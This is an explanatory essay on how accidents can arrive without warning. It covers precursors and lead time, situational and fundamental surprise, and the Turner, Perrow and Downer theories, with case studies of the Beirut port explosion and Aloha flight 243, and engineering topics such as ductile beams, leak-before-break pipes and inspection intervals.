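# Preparing for accidents that come without warning

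## What does it mean for an accident to come without warning?

Safety engineers try to keep technical systems from harming people. They do much of this work during design, when they thicken a wall, add a relief valve or remove a dangerous material from the process. Another part of the work is emergency preparedness, which covers the plans, drills, alarms and crews needed when something goes wrong anyway. Emergency preparedness mostly relies on somebody noticing a problem, working out what it is and acting before the worst happens. Structures, reactors, aircraft, hospitals and software can all fail without giving anyone that chance, and people now worry that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could too.

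The phrase "without warning" covers several quite different situations, and a remedy that suits one can be useless in another.

### Two tanks

Two steel tanks hold gas under pressure, and either may burst. In one, a cooling fault is raising the pressure, and a gauge on the outside shows the rise. In the other, the pressure is normal and steady, but a crack is growing on the inner face of the wall, where nobody can see it.

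The hazard is the same in both cases. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and Hendershot (2004) stresses in *Inherently Safer Design* that it belongs to the material or to the conditions of its use. A cylinder of compressed air is a hazard even when nothing is wrong, because of the energy inside it. The accident is the burst, which turns the potential for harm into actual harm.

"Precursor" is harder to define. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) uses a deliberately broad definition that covers the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reserves the word for events above a set level of severity. *A Note on Definitions* (2004), an appendix to the same volume, records that some people meant only the events immediately before an accident, while others included slow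 shifts in an organisation's culture. For the question of warning, the useful definition is an event or condition that precedes an accident and could have revealed that the accident was becoming more likely. The rising pressure is a precursor in this sense, and so is the crack, since an inspector with the right instrument could have found it.

The cracked tank gives no warning, meaning a cue that someone notices, understands and receives early enough to act on. A cue can fail on any of these counts: the gauge may hang where nobody looks, the operator may blame the reading on a faulty gauge, or the needle may jump one second before the burst. Hendershot opens his chapter with Cicero's remark that warning of an evil is justified only if the warning comes with a way of escape. Engineers would benefit from using the word "warning" about as strictly.

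Lead time is the time between the first usable cue and the start of the accident. The tank with the gauge might give half an hour. The cracked tank gives none if it is brittle enough to rupture with little visible deformation beforehand, because the rupture is then the first usable cue.

### Three meanings of "without warning"

People sometimes know what kind of accident may happen but not when. We can call this the unknown moment. *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator prompted by the Fukushima accident, calls it "ignorance of when" and gives earthquakes and tsunamis as examples. Scientists understand their mechanisms at least in part but cannot forecast their dates. The review also cites a study of anaesthetists by Cuvelier and colleagues, who call a situation "potential" if the anaesthetist had thought before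 the operation that it might arise but could not tell when. Similarly, a company with several hundred ageing tanks can expect some cracks, and perhaps estimate how many, but cannot say when they will appear.

In other cases there were signs, but people overlooked them or explained them away. The committee's list of accidents with missed signals or dismissed alerts includes the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Concorde crash. Such accidents feel sudden to those caught up in them. Shorrock (2022), the editor of the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*, writes that a "fast surprise" may develop out of sight for years and then become observable within seconds. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), another chapter from the same workshop, raises the possibility that even events "out of the blue" would prove to have precursors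 if their full history were available.

Missed signs are easy to find afterwards, though. The committee itself warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an accident that anyone watching the system should have considered it highly likely. A sign counts as a missed warning only if people at the time could have told it apart from similar signs that led to nothing. Paries and Somvang's category "ignorance of why" covers this difficulty. It includes cases where people know of a phenomenon but don't connect it with an explanation they already have, because the signals are too weak or the diagnosis is wrong.

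Some accidents are of a kind that nobody had imagined. Paries and Somvang call this "ignorance of what" and give mad cow disease and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as examples. Cuvelier and colleagues, in their study of anaesthetists, call such situations "unthought-of".

The line between accidents that come at an unknown moment and accidents of a kind nobody imagined is gradual. Ron Westrum's typology, which Paries and Somvang also report, separates "regular" threats, which occur often enough for a standard response, from "unexampled" events, which are outside people's collective experience. He places "irregular" threats, such as the explosion aboard Apollo 13, between the two. Someone could have described any one of these irregular threats beforehand, but so many similar, improbable and devastating events are possible that nobody can prepare for each.

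Evidence from aviation suggests that how well people handle an emergency depends a lot on whether anyone thought of it beforehand. According to a 2005 NASA report cited by Paries and Somvang, flight crews handled over 86 percent of "textbook" emergencies (those with a checklist) well, but only about 7 percent of the others. Paries and Somvang conclude that how much an event disrupts people depends much more on whether it was anticipated than on how severe the threat is. This probably goes further than the numbers allow, because crews filed the reports voluntarily and emergencies without a checklist may be harder in themselves. That could explain part of the gap, though the gap is very large.

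### Situational and fundamental surprise

Safety researchers now describe unimagined accidents using a distinction drawn by Zvi Lanir, an Israeli scholar of intelligence failures. A situational surprise is an event that people did not expect at that moment but that fits their understanding of how things work. A fundamental surprise shows that this understanding is wrong. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) reports four differences between the two, and the cracked tank can illustrate each.

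- A burst tank is compatible with what an engineer believes if she knows that steel cracks. If everyone at the plant was certain that this steel could not crack, the burst refutes a basic belief.
- The engineer who knows about cracks can say in advance what to look for. Her counterpart who thinks cracks impossible has no reason to look for anything.
- Advance information prevents a situational surprise: told that the wall will fail on Tuesday, the owner empties the tank on Monday. For people who hold cracks to be impossible, the same message is itself the shock, so the information causes the surprise.
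- Learning comes easily after a situational surprise (inspect more often, keep a spare tank). After a fundamental one people have to give up something they took for granted, and they tend to resist.

Wears and Webb studied a case that had both kinds of surprise. A network component failed at a large American teaching hospital and took down nearly all of its computing for 67 hours. The hospital cancelled 52 major procedures, diverted at least 70 ambulances and had direct costs of close to $4 million, though as far as anyone knows no patient was harmed. The failed component was easy to understand, and the hospital had been through a total computer failure 13 years earlier. But when technicians replaced the part, the system would not restart. It was blocked by software modules that the staff did not know were there, left over from a half-abandoned project meant to provide "high availability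 computing". A second hardware fault then delayed the repair, and after that the technicians found that the old project had also changed the permissions on the start-up files, so nobody in the department could repair them.

The broken component was a situational surprise. The permissions were a fundamental one, because the staff had believed that they understood their own system and that only sabotage could compromise the most privileged level of access. Lanir compares cases where one kind of surprise emerges through the other to plaster falling off a wall and exposing the cracks behind it, without explaining how they got there. Most of the hospital kept focusing on the broken component, an explanation that came first and that anyone could follow. The full picture took about 36 hours to emerge and was hard for non-technical leaders to grasp. The deeper lesson stayed largely inside the computing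 department. Wears and Webb regard this retreat into a local, technical explanation as the classic error after a fundamental surprise.

The safety researcher David Woods draws the distinction slightly differently. In an interview that Shorrock condensed in *On Being Prepared to Be Surprised*, Woods describes situational and fundamental surprise as two forms of response, in which people either fine-tune their model of the world or rebuild it. On this view, the hospital's managers and technicians could be surprised in different ways by the same event, which is roughly what happened.

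Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, reserves the term "fundamental surprise" for scenarios that nobody ever considered possible, and thinks that they should be rare. He excludes both Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. In 1973, Israeli intelligence had ample evidence of the coming attack but discounted it because of a preconception. By Lanir's test, however, an attack that overturns a ruling preconception seems to be a fundamental surprise even if the evidence was available. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because, if Bar is right, many of the accidents that people call unimaginable are cases of missed signs, and better listening would have helped. The hospital case slightly supports his view. Whoever changed the permissions presumably knew of the change, so "nobody had conceived of it" may have meant that nobody in a position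 to act had. According to a later version of the hospital study, though, some surprises have no precursor events or slow organisational drift that could have given even soft signals.

### The timeline of an accident

All of these cases share a timeline with four points. The first is a latent fault, such as the first tiny crack or the changed permissions, which may lie dormant for years. The second is the first usable cue, the third is the onset of the accident, and the fourth is the moment when the harm becomes irreversible. In a bad case, the cue and the onset come at the same time.

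If the needle on the tank's gauge leaves its normal band at 14:00 and the tank would burst at 14:30, the lead time is 30 minutes. But venting the gas takes five minutes to bring the pressure down, so an operator must open the valve by 14:25. The available time, from the first usable cue to the last moment when the harm can be prevented, is therefore 25 minutes.

Available time can also be longer than lead time. Suppose the gas is toxic and takes ten minutes to drift to the nearest houses. If the cracked tank bursts at 14:30, the workers beside it have no available time, but the residents have ten minutes to shut their windows or leave if someone alerts them at once. Whether an accident comes without warning therefore depends on which people and which harm we are considering.

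Required time is the time it takes to notice the cue, diagnose the problem, decide and act. NRC guidance on analyzing operators' actions during reactor fires adds the time for diagnosis to the time for execution, including the walk to the equipment, and requires that the sum not exceed the time available. If it does, or if fire has disabled every cue the operators would need for the diagnosis, the analyst must assume that the action is certain to fail. Nuclear analysts start the clock a little differently. On the timeline in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, the window runs from the reactor's shutdown to the undesired end state, and the delay before the cue takes up the first part of it.

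A loud, clear alarm can therefore still come too late to be a warning. If the crew needs 40 minutes and has 25, it is hardly better off with the tank that has a gauge than with the one that has a crack.

### Which safeguards need a cue

The best way to deal with a hazard is to remove it. Hendershot describes a European company that had stored many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, and switched to making it on demand and feeding it straight into production. Where a hazard remains, engineers have three kinds of safeguard, which differ in what information they require and when.

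Passive protection works without anyone or anything detecting a problem. Hendershot's example is a vessel built to withstand 200 pounds per square inch, holding a reaction that could reach at most 120 if it ran away. Distance between a tank and the nearest houses is also passive protection. In automatic protection, a machine detects the problem and acts. For example, a switch senses that a storage tank is about to overflow, closes the feed valve and stops the pump. Human response depends on people, such as an operator who has learned to shut off the feeds and cool the reactor when its temperature passes 75°C. An alarm that only rings counts as human response, because someone still has to act on it. The same equipment can be used for automatic protection or human response. Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of a water spray that a machine or an operator may turn on.

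Only passive protection works without a cue. Automatic protection needs a cue that an installed sensor can measure, but it may then react far faster than a person. Human response needs a cue that people can notice and interpret, and enough time for everything that follows. Hendershot ranks passive protection as the most reliable, followed by automatic protection and then human response, though this order holds "usually (but not always)". The boundaries between categories are not sharp. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) notes that people may disagree about whether a vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is passive protection or an inherently safer design, but it does not consider the question important.

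Passive protection also depends on foresight. It doesn't require knowing when an accident will happen, but somebody had to anticipate the kind of accident and estimate its size to build the vessel for 200 pounds. It can also deteriorate unnoticed, as in the cracked tank, where the steel wall is a passive safeguard and the crack is its failure. A pressure switch would not help there, because the pressure stays normal until the tank gives way, but the distance to the houses would.

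The hospital's preparations for other emergencies helped it handle the computer failure. It is in a hurricane-prone area and had a well-rehearsed command team, which took charge. It also used pre-printed armbands with reserved patient numbers, intended for a large number of casualties, to track patients while the normal numbering was down. Nobody had foreseen the cause, but much of the effect was familiar, since other emergencies can also leave a hospital short of what it needs to do its work.

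| Meaning of "without warning" | What people can foresee | What people can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown moment | The kind of accident, often its rough size and frequency; no date | Passive protection built for that size; automatic protection where a sensor can catch the onset; a human response where the available time is long enough |
| Missed signs | The kind and, if someone reads the signs correctly, its growing likelihood | Inspection and reporting, with somebody who has the authority to act on a sign; the safeguards for an unknown moment, in case the sign slips through |
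| Unimagined kind | Neither kind nor moment; sometimes the consequences, such as the loss of all computers | Distance and other protection that does not depend on the cause; general means of response, such as a practised command team |

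## Do accidents that seem sudden have earlier signs?

The British sociologist Barry Turner repeatedly found that people had missed signs before a disaster, and he called such disasters failures of foresight. Until the late 1970s, engineers did most of the research on technological accidents, and they looked for the part that broke. Turner instead read the reports of public inquiries to find out what people had known beforehand. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared three cases, and his book *Man-Made Disasters* followed two years later.

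Two other sociologists doubt that every accident has earlier signs. Charles Perrow argued that some accidents come from combinations of faults too trivial to count as signs. John Downer argues that some come from well-founded engineering beliefs that turn out to be false.

### The incubation period

Turner's scheme begins with a normal state, in which people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. During the incubation period that follows, events that contradict those beliefs pile up because people miss or misread them. Eventually a precipitating event exposes the accumulated faults, and the disaster begins at once. Rescue comes next, and then a slower stage in which people revise their beliefs.

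*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists the reasons Turner gave for why people miss the signs. They hold rigid assumptions, focus on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, or brush off complaints from outsiders. Information gets lost or garbled in a complicated organisation. Precautions go out of date, so nobody notices when people break them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst.

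Turner also thought that a large disaster needs time and an organisation's resources. One person's mistake rarely does that much damage without them, and he thought a series of random events was very unlikely to cause such a disaster.

### Beirut, 2013 to 2020

The explosion in Beirut's port on 4 August 2020 killed 218 people, wounded 7,000 and damaged 77,000 apartments. What exploded was ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser also used to make explosives. A ship called the *Rhosus* had brought 2,750 tonnes of it in November 2013, and the authorities moved it into a warehouse, hangar 12, in October 2014. Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021) draws on more than 100 documents to reconstruct who knew of the danger.

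| Date | Who raised or learned of the danger | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | A customs official alerts colleagues to the dangerous cargo | Customs excuses the shipping agent for leaving its description off a key list |
| April 2014 | The captain's lawyers warn the port of an explosion and attach 16 pages on earlier ammonium nitrate disasters | The transport ministry tells the state's lawyers mainly that the ship may sink |
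| October 2014 and May 2015 | Nehme Brax, a customs official at the port, writes of the disaster that a fire could cause and proposes handing the material to the army | The material stays in the hangar |
| February 2016 | Customs tells the army that the material contains 34.7 percent nitrogen, above the 33.5 percent at which Lebanese law treats it as an explosive | The army replies that it has no need of it |
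| May 2020 | Joseph Naddaf, an officer of the State Security agency, reports that a fire would cause a huge explosion, catastrophic for the port | A prosecutor orders guards for the hangar and repairs to its doors and walls |
| 20 July 2020 | The president and prime minister receive a State Security report that calls the material highly explosive | The report concentrates on theft and omits Naddaf's sentence about a catastrophic explosion |
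| 3 August 2020 | The minister of public works receives a copy | The hangar explodes the next day |

Much of this closely matches Turner's account. The lawyers were outsiders, and the most important part of their complaint was lost as it was passed up. The leaking ship was a decoy that drew attention away from the danger of the cargo. Officials wanted the cargo off before the ship sank, and years after they had moved it, the minister's letters still dealt with the ship and the storage costs. Theft later became a second decoy. The prosecutor ordered repairs to the hangar because thieves could walk in, and the repair work may have set off the explosion.

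But Turner used the term "incubation" only for events that people fail to notice or misread, and Brax and Naddaf recognized the danger and put it in writing. The interior minister of the time and the head of another security agency have acknowledged that they knew about the cargo, but said that acting on it was outside their jurisdiction. Lebanon's main political factions had divided the seats on the port's managing committee among themselves. Several ministries and security services had overlapping duties there, and none of the many officials who could see the hazard was clearly responsible for removing it.

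Nobody could have predicted the day of the accident, but that wasn't necessary to justify removing the material, because the reasons for doing so were just as good on any day in nearly six years. Knowing the danger would also have justified a plan for a fire in the hangar, but Human Rights Watch found that no agency had made an adequate one. According to a media report it cites, the local fire station sent its crew after a State Security officer said the hangar held only fireworks.

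### Normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The accident began when moisture from a blocked filter upset the valves that fed water to the cooling system. The valves on the backup supply were closed, but a tag hanging in the control room hid the light that showed this. Then a relief valve stuck open while another light indicated that it had shut. Each fault was harmless by itself, and operators of a large plant deal with faults like these all the time.

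Perrow thinks such accidents are most likely in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means the parts affect each other in unfamiliar, unexpected and hard-to-see ways. The other is tight coupling, which means effects spread quickly and automatically, leaving people little chance to step in. Nuclear plants have both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a crisis in the sociology department won't stop work in the physics department. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple.

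Rare coincidences matter in such a system because so many are possible. Suppose a plant has a billion possible combinations of small faults, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year. An engineer would be right to ignore any one combination, but if the combinations are independent, the chance that at least one occurs that year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63 percent.

If Perrow is right, no inspector could have recognised the signs of such an accident beforehand, because the faults that combine to cause it look the same as the thousands that cause no accident. Better vigilance would achieve little, and the only sure defence would be not to build certain systems.

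His best-known example, Three Mile Island, is less clear-cut, however. In September 1977, 18 months before that accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also misjudged the state of the reactor. The reactor was running at low power, and they caught the problem in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors then urged clearer instructions for operators, but these had not reached Three Mile Island when the valve there stuck. The exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island was new, but the most dangerous part of it had happened before. This is presumably why the National Academy of Engineering's committee included Three Mile Island in its list of accidents with missed signals.

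Perrow thought that most accidents came from a major failure that somebody could have prevented, and he later attributed the "vast majority" of disasters to organisational and cultural causes. He did not count Chernobyl, the Challenger disaster or the chemical release at Bhopal as normal accidents. The second edition of Turner's book, which his colleague Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, notes that complexity and coupling have proved hard to use in analysis and probably overlap. If investigators can always find some complexity after an accident, they can use it to excuse everyone involved.

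### Epistemic accidents and Aloha flight 243

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, accepts that normal accidents exist but thinks there is another kind that nobody can foresee. He calls an accident epistemic if it happens because a technological assumption proves wrong, even though people had good reasons for holding it. Engineers can't test a machine in every condition it will meet, so they use their existing theories to decide which conditions matter. If a theory is wrong, the tests may leave out the condition that would have exposed it.

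His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 on a short flight between Hawaiian islands lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. The rushing air swept a flight attendant out to her death. The pilots landed with everyone else alive.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to withstand tears. Its engineers divided the skin into panels about 10 inches square, with straps between them to redirect a crack, so that a single panel would flap open and release the pressure safely. The design could tolerate a tear of 40 inches. To test it, they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks.

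The test fuselage, though, was new, properly bonded and dry, while the Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and flew in warm, salty air. Faults in its bonding let salt water in between the metal sheets, and tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed they could not grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. On flight 243, many small cracks suddenly joined into a large one, and the straps did not stop it.

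Perrow's accidents come from freak combinations of faults that will probably never recur, but an epistemic accident can recur because every aircraft of the same design is built on the same false belief. Two Comet airliners crashed within four months in 1954 before investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue around the windows. Engineers can learn a lot from such accidents, but Downer argues that they can do so only afterwards. He says the warning signals on flight 243 "were only visible in retrospect".

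The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, disagreed. In a letter to the airline, NTSB (1989) concluded that Aloha had enough information to find and repair the damage. The airline had already discovered a 7.5-inch crack on another of its 737s, along the same joint between sheets of skin. Boeing had issued a bulletin on inspecting and repairing these joints in 1972, revised it in 1974 and upgraded it to an alert in 1987. One passenger saw a crack in the fuselage as she boarded the flight, but she told nobody.

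The airline's inspection schedule was also less safe than it looked. Aloha inspected the aircraft's structure every 15,000 flying hours, and Boeing recommended every 20,000. But fatigue depends mostly on how often the cabin is pressurised, which happens about once per flight, and Aloha's flights were very short. Its aircraft went through about three pressurisation cycles an hour, while Boeing had assumed one and a half, so they accumulated about 45,000 cycles between inspections instead of 30,000.

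The airline's inspections were poor. Five months before the accident, inspectors examined another joint on the same aircraft and missed cracks of 0.09 to 0.13 inches, although their instrument could reliably detect any crack larger than 0.08 inches. They had to look closely at about 1,300 rivets from scaffolding, and the airline did most of its maintenance at night. The inspector who found the cracks that the airline did repair had only two hours of formal training on record. This doesn't prove that a better inspector would have caught the fatal cracks, because those were in a different joint.

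The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not require anyone to check that joint either. Boeing's alert called for inspecting all the joints, but the FAA made only some of the inspections compulsory. NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the airline's maintenance programme as the probable cause and lists the FAA's omission among the contributing factors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*, one board member dissented because he thought the whole airline system shared the blame for neglecting its ageing aircraft. Downer notes that Aloha protested that it had met every FAA requirement.

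Downer seems right that engineers had reasons to trust the straps, and their mistake helps explain why the roof came off instead of a single panel flapping open. But he seems wrong about the accident as a whole, because engineers had known for 16 years that these joints came apart, corroded and cracked. An airline that followed Boeing's advice would probably have found the damage even if it still believed the false theory about how cracks spread. The first Comet crash may be a better example of his category.

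### What hindsight does to the evidence

The NTSB's list of signs also deserves some suspicion, because the people who drew it up knew how the flight had ended. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment of how likely it was. In one experiment, students read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group did not learn the outcome, and four other groups each read that a different one had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

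Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who believed it had happened gave it about 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were about 21 and 38 percent. The bias remained when Fischhoff told other participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome. In a related study with Ruth Beyth, students estimated the chances of possible results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they later tried to recall their estimates for events they believed had happened, they tended to remember them as higher than they were.

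An investigator who thinks a sign should have been obvious may therefore be greatly overestimating its importance. Turner knew this danger and asked readers not to judge decision-makers too harshly using knowledge they had lacked. Documents from before an accident help, because memory can't have changed them. Naddaf wrote his sentence about a catastrophic explosion ten weeks before one happened. Boeing's bulletins also predate the accident, but that doesn't show how alarming they looked among everything else an airline's engineers had to read.

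Another problem, which Perrow pointed out, is that inquiries examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. To judge how useful the signs at Aloha were as warnings, it would help to know how many other airlines had received the same bulletins and found similar cracks but never lost a roof.

### How often a sign is followed by an accident

Invented figures can show how much those other cases matter. Suppose that a certain sign precedes 90 percent of accidents of some kind at a plant, that it also appears in 5 percent of ordinary years, and that there is one accident per 10,000 years. Over 10,000 years the sign then appears in about 500 ordinary years and precedes 0.9 accidents:

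P(accident | sign) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0018

An accident follows about one in 556 appearances of the sign. An investigator who studies only accidents will find the sign before nine out of ten of them and wonder how anyone could have missed it. But someone who works at the plant for 40 years will see the sign about twice, and almost certainly no accident will follow either time.

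Making the sign more sensitive hardly helps. If it preceded every accident instead of 90 percent of them, an accident would still follow only one appearance in 501. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the sign appeared in 0.1 percent of ordinary years, an accident would follow about one appearance in 12. Combining signs also works well. When two independent signs of the original quality appear together, an accident follows about one time in 32. The signs have to be independent because two gauges connected to the same faulty sensor count as only one sign.

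A sign that is usually a false alarm can still be worth acting on. In the original example, the sign raises the chance of an accident from the average of one in 10,000 to 18 in 10,000, or about one in 556. A precaution that is certain to work is then worth taking if it costs less than 1/556 of the harm it would prevent. The Beirut explosion caused at least $3.8 billion in material damage, according to the World Bank. At those odds, the damage alone would have justified spending nearly $7 million to prevent it, even without counting the deaths. Shutting down a whole airline or power grid is harder to justify, because people would have to pay for the shutdown hundreds of times to prevent one accident.

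This partly excuses people who ignore an ambiguous crack or a flickering gauge. It excuses the officials in Beirut much less, because they knew what was in the hangar and could have had it removed.

### Counting precursors

In 1979 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to study warning signs without waiting for a disaster. The programme reviews events at US commercial reactors, including the great majority that end harmlessly. For each event that looks serious, analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to reactor core damage.

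Suppose, again with invented figures, that a storm cuts a plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is out for repair. The other generator fails to start one time in 50, a steam-driven backup pump fails one time in 20, and one time in 10 the crew can't restore power before the fuel overheats. The conditional probability of core damage is then 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. If equipment is broken but nothing else happens, analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

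An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The storm is an ordinary precursor by this standard, but only if the generators' failures are independent. If contaminated fuel disabled the first generator and the second uses the same fuel, the second might fail half the time. The result would then rise to one in 400, making the storm a significant precursor.

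Significant precursors are rare. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck open in 1977, found that leaking boric acid had corroded a cavity in the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's analysts estimated that the damage had added about six in 1,000 to the probability of core damage. The programme identified no other significant precursor in the next two decades.

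The cavity grew for years before anyone found it, and it did not appear in the count during that time because the programme can include only faults that somebody has discovered and reported. Slow changes in how a plant's managers treat safety, which Turner would have looked for, are also hard to express as a failed pump or valve. The analysts can calculate only with the accident sequences in their models. At Fukushima, a calculation that left out a tsunami high enough to flood the backup generators would have missed how the plant failed.

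## Why do some failures give warning and others none?

A paper clip bends a long way before it snaps, but a glass rod breaks with hardly any change in shape. Engineers call the first kind of failure ductile and the second brittle. People missed warning signs in Beirut and at Aloha, but whether there are any signs to notice depends on how a thing fails. The material has a lot to do with that, but so does the design, because a designer who combines a ductile material with a brittle one can often choose which gives way first.

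### Reinforced concrete beams

Concrete resists squeezing well but cracks easily when stretched. A loaded beam sags slightly, which squeezes its top and stretches its bottom, so builders cast steel bars near the bottom to carry the pull. Ordinary reinforcing steel yields, or starts to stretch permanently, at a strain of about 0.002 (0.2 percent of its length) and can stretch many times further before it snaps. Concrete crushes at a strain of about 0.003.

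The amount of steel decides which happens first. Suppose the bars lie 500 mm below the top of the beam, and the squeezed zone at the top is c mm deep. Strain changes in a straight line from top to bottom, so when the concrete crushes, the strain in the steel is

0.003 × (500 − c) / c

With a moderate amount of steel, c might be 100 mm. The steel strain is then 0.012, about six times the yield strain. By that point the beam has sagged badly and wide cracks have opened along its underside. With three times as much steel, a deeper zone of concrete must balance the stronger pull, and c grows to about 300 mm. The steel strain is then only 0.002, so the bars have barely reached their yield point when the concrete at the top bursts, and the beam has sagged little beforehand.

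An owner who adds steel bars to strengthen a beam can remove the warning it would give before failing. A supplier who delivers stronger steel than the designer ordered can do the same by accident.

Too little steel is also dangerous. The concrete on the underside of a beam carries some of the pull until it cracks. The bars then suddenly have to carry all of it, and if they are too thin they snap, so the beam collapses as soon as it first cracks. Codes therefore require enough steel to make a beam at least as strong after cracking as before.

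The American Concrete Institute's building code also requires the steel in ordinary beams to stretch well past yielding before the concrete crushes. Designers may count on 90 percent of the calculated strength of such a beam. For columns in which the concrete crushes first, the figure can be as low as 65 percent, so these columns need about 38 percent more calculated strength for the same load. The figure is lower partly because these columns give little warning before they fail, but also because they depend more on the quality of the concrete and a column usually holds up more of the building than a beam does.

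Sagging is useful as a warning only if the load grows slowly and someone who understands the sign is there to see it. A beam hit by a lorry may sag and fail in a fraction of a second. Ductility still helps then, because a yielding beam keeps carrying load and passes some of it to its neighbours. This is one reason some buildings survive the loss of a part.

### Pipes that leak before they break

A crack in a pressurised pipe usually starts on the inside, where nobody can see it. If it grows through the wall while still short, operators can notice the leak and shut the system down before the pipe breaks. Engineers call this leak-before-break. It works only if the crack leaks enough to be detected before it reaches its critical size, the length at which it spreads along the pipe by itself.

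The critical size depends on the stress σ in the wall and on the steel's toughness K, its resistance to the spread of cracks. Leaving aside the curvature of the pipe, the critical length of a crack through the wall is

L = (2/π) × (K/σ)²

In a pipe with a wall 20 mm thick under a stress of 150 megapascals, a crack that spreads as a half-circle from the inner surface is about 40 mm long when it comes through. For a tough steel with K = 150 MPa√m, the critical length is about 640 mm, so the crack can leak for a long time before the pipe is in danger. If cold or radiation has embrittled the steel and K is only 30, the critical length is about 25 mm. The crack is already longer than that when it comes through, so the pipe leaks and breaks at the same time.

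The leak also has to be large enough to notice, since a tight crack may leak only slightly. The NRC's guidance is to leave a margin on both leak rate and crack length. Analysts take a crack that would leak at ten times the lowest rate the plant's instruments can detect, then show that the critical crack is at least twice as long.

Some cracks don't follow this pattern. Corrosion can spread a shallow crack around the whole inside of a pipe, which may then lose most of its strength before it leaks. A water hammer, the pressure surge when moving water stops abruptly, can break a pipe whose crack would have been harmless in normal use. The NRC therefore doesn't accept the argument for pipes that are likely to break from such causes.

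Since 1987, where the NRC accepts that a pipe will leak before it breaks, US plants have been able to leave out the heavy restraints that stop a broken pipe from whipping around. But they must still design their containment buildings and emergency cooling for a complete break, since these protections matter most if a pipe breaks without leaking first.

### Inspecting often enough

Maintenance engineers use a similar idea for equipment in general. They call the point when a fault becomes detectable P, for potential failure, and the point when the equipment stops doing its job F, for functional failure. A worn bearing, for example, may vibrate noticeably for weeks before it seizes. The time from P to F is the P-F interval, and unless a sensor monitors the equipment continuously, somebody has to inspect it during that time to catch the fault.

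Suppose the P-F interval is eight weeks. If a mechanic checks the bearing every ten weeks, one fault in five will develop and end in failure between two checks. A check every eight weeks would in principle catch every fault, but some only on the last day. With a check every four weeks, at least four weeks remain for repairs. If a replacement takes five weeks to arrive, the checks must be at most three weeks apart. In general, the time between checks can be no longer than the P-F interval minus the time needed to act.

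More frequent checks also give the mechanic a second chance to find a fault. If he misses one fault in ten at each check, two checks could cut the misses to one in a hundred, though the same person with the same instrument tends to miss the same crack twice. The time between warning and failure also varies from one bearing to the next, so a schedule based on the average is too infrequent for the bearings that fail fastest.

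The P-F interval is part of reliability-centred maintenance, a method that grew out of civil aviation. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report that the US Department of Defense commissioned from United Airlines, described the method. Airlines had widely used the simpler method of overhauling or replacing parts at a fixed age, which works if parts wear out. But according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference, the probability of failure did not rise systematically over time in most of the cases that Nowlan and Heap identified. AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47* explains that the research found six patterns of failure, and that most aircraft components outside the structure do not fail mainly from age-related wear.

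A pump may have a one-in-ten chance of failing in the next 100 hours whether it is new or has run for 5,000 hours. Replacing the old pump would not make failure less likely, and would make it more likely if mechanics sometimes install pumps badly. The pump's age doesn't help predict when it will fail, so any warning has to come from its condition. The first of the report's four maintenance tasks, as Chemical Processing's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* lists them, is to inspect an item for a potential failure.

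An aircraft's structure is different, because metal fatigue builds up with use, as it did on the Aloha aircraft. But some parts, including many electronic ones, go from working to failed with no detectable stage in between. Their P-F interval is practically zero, so no inspections can be frequent enough to catch the failure in advance. The remaining options are to fit a spare, change the design or accept the failure.

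### Paying for suddenness

If a structure can't give warning, designers can at least make its collapse less likely. Structural engineers measure safety with the reliability index, β. They take the average margin between a structure's strength and the highest load it will face in a year, and divide it by the standard deviation of that margin. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the probability of failure in a year is

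P = Φ(−β)

where Φ is the normal distribution function.

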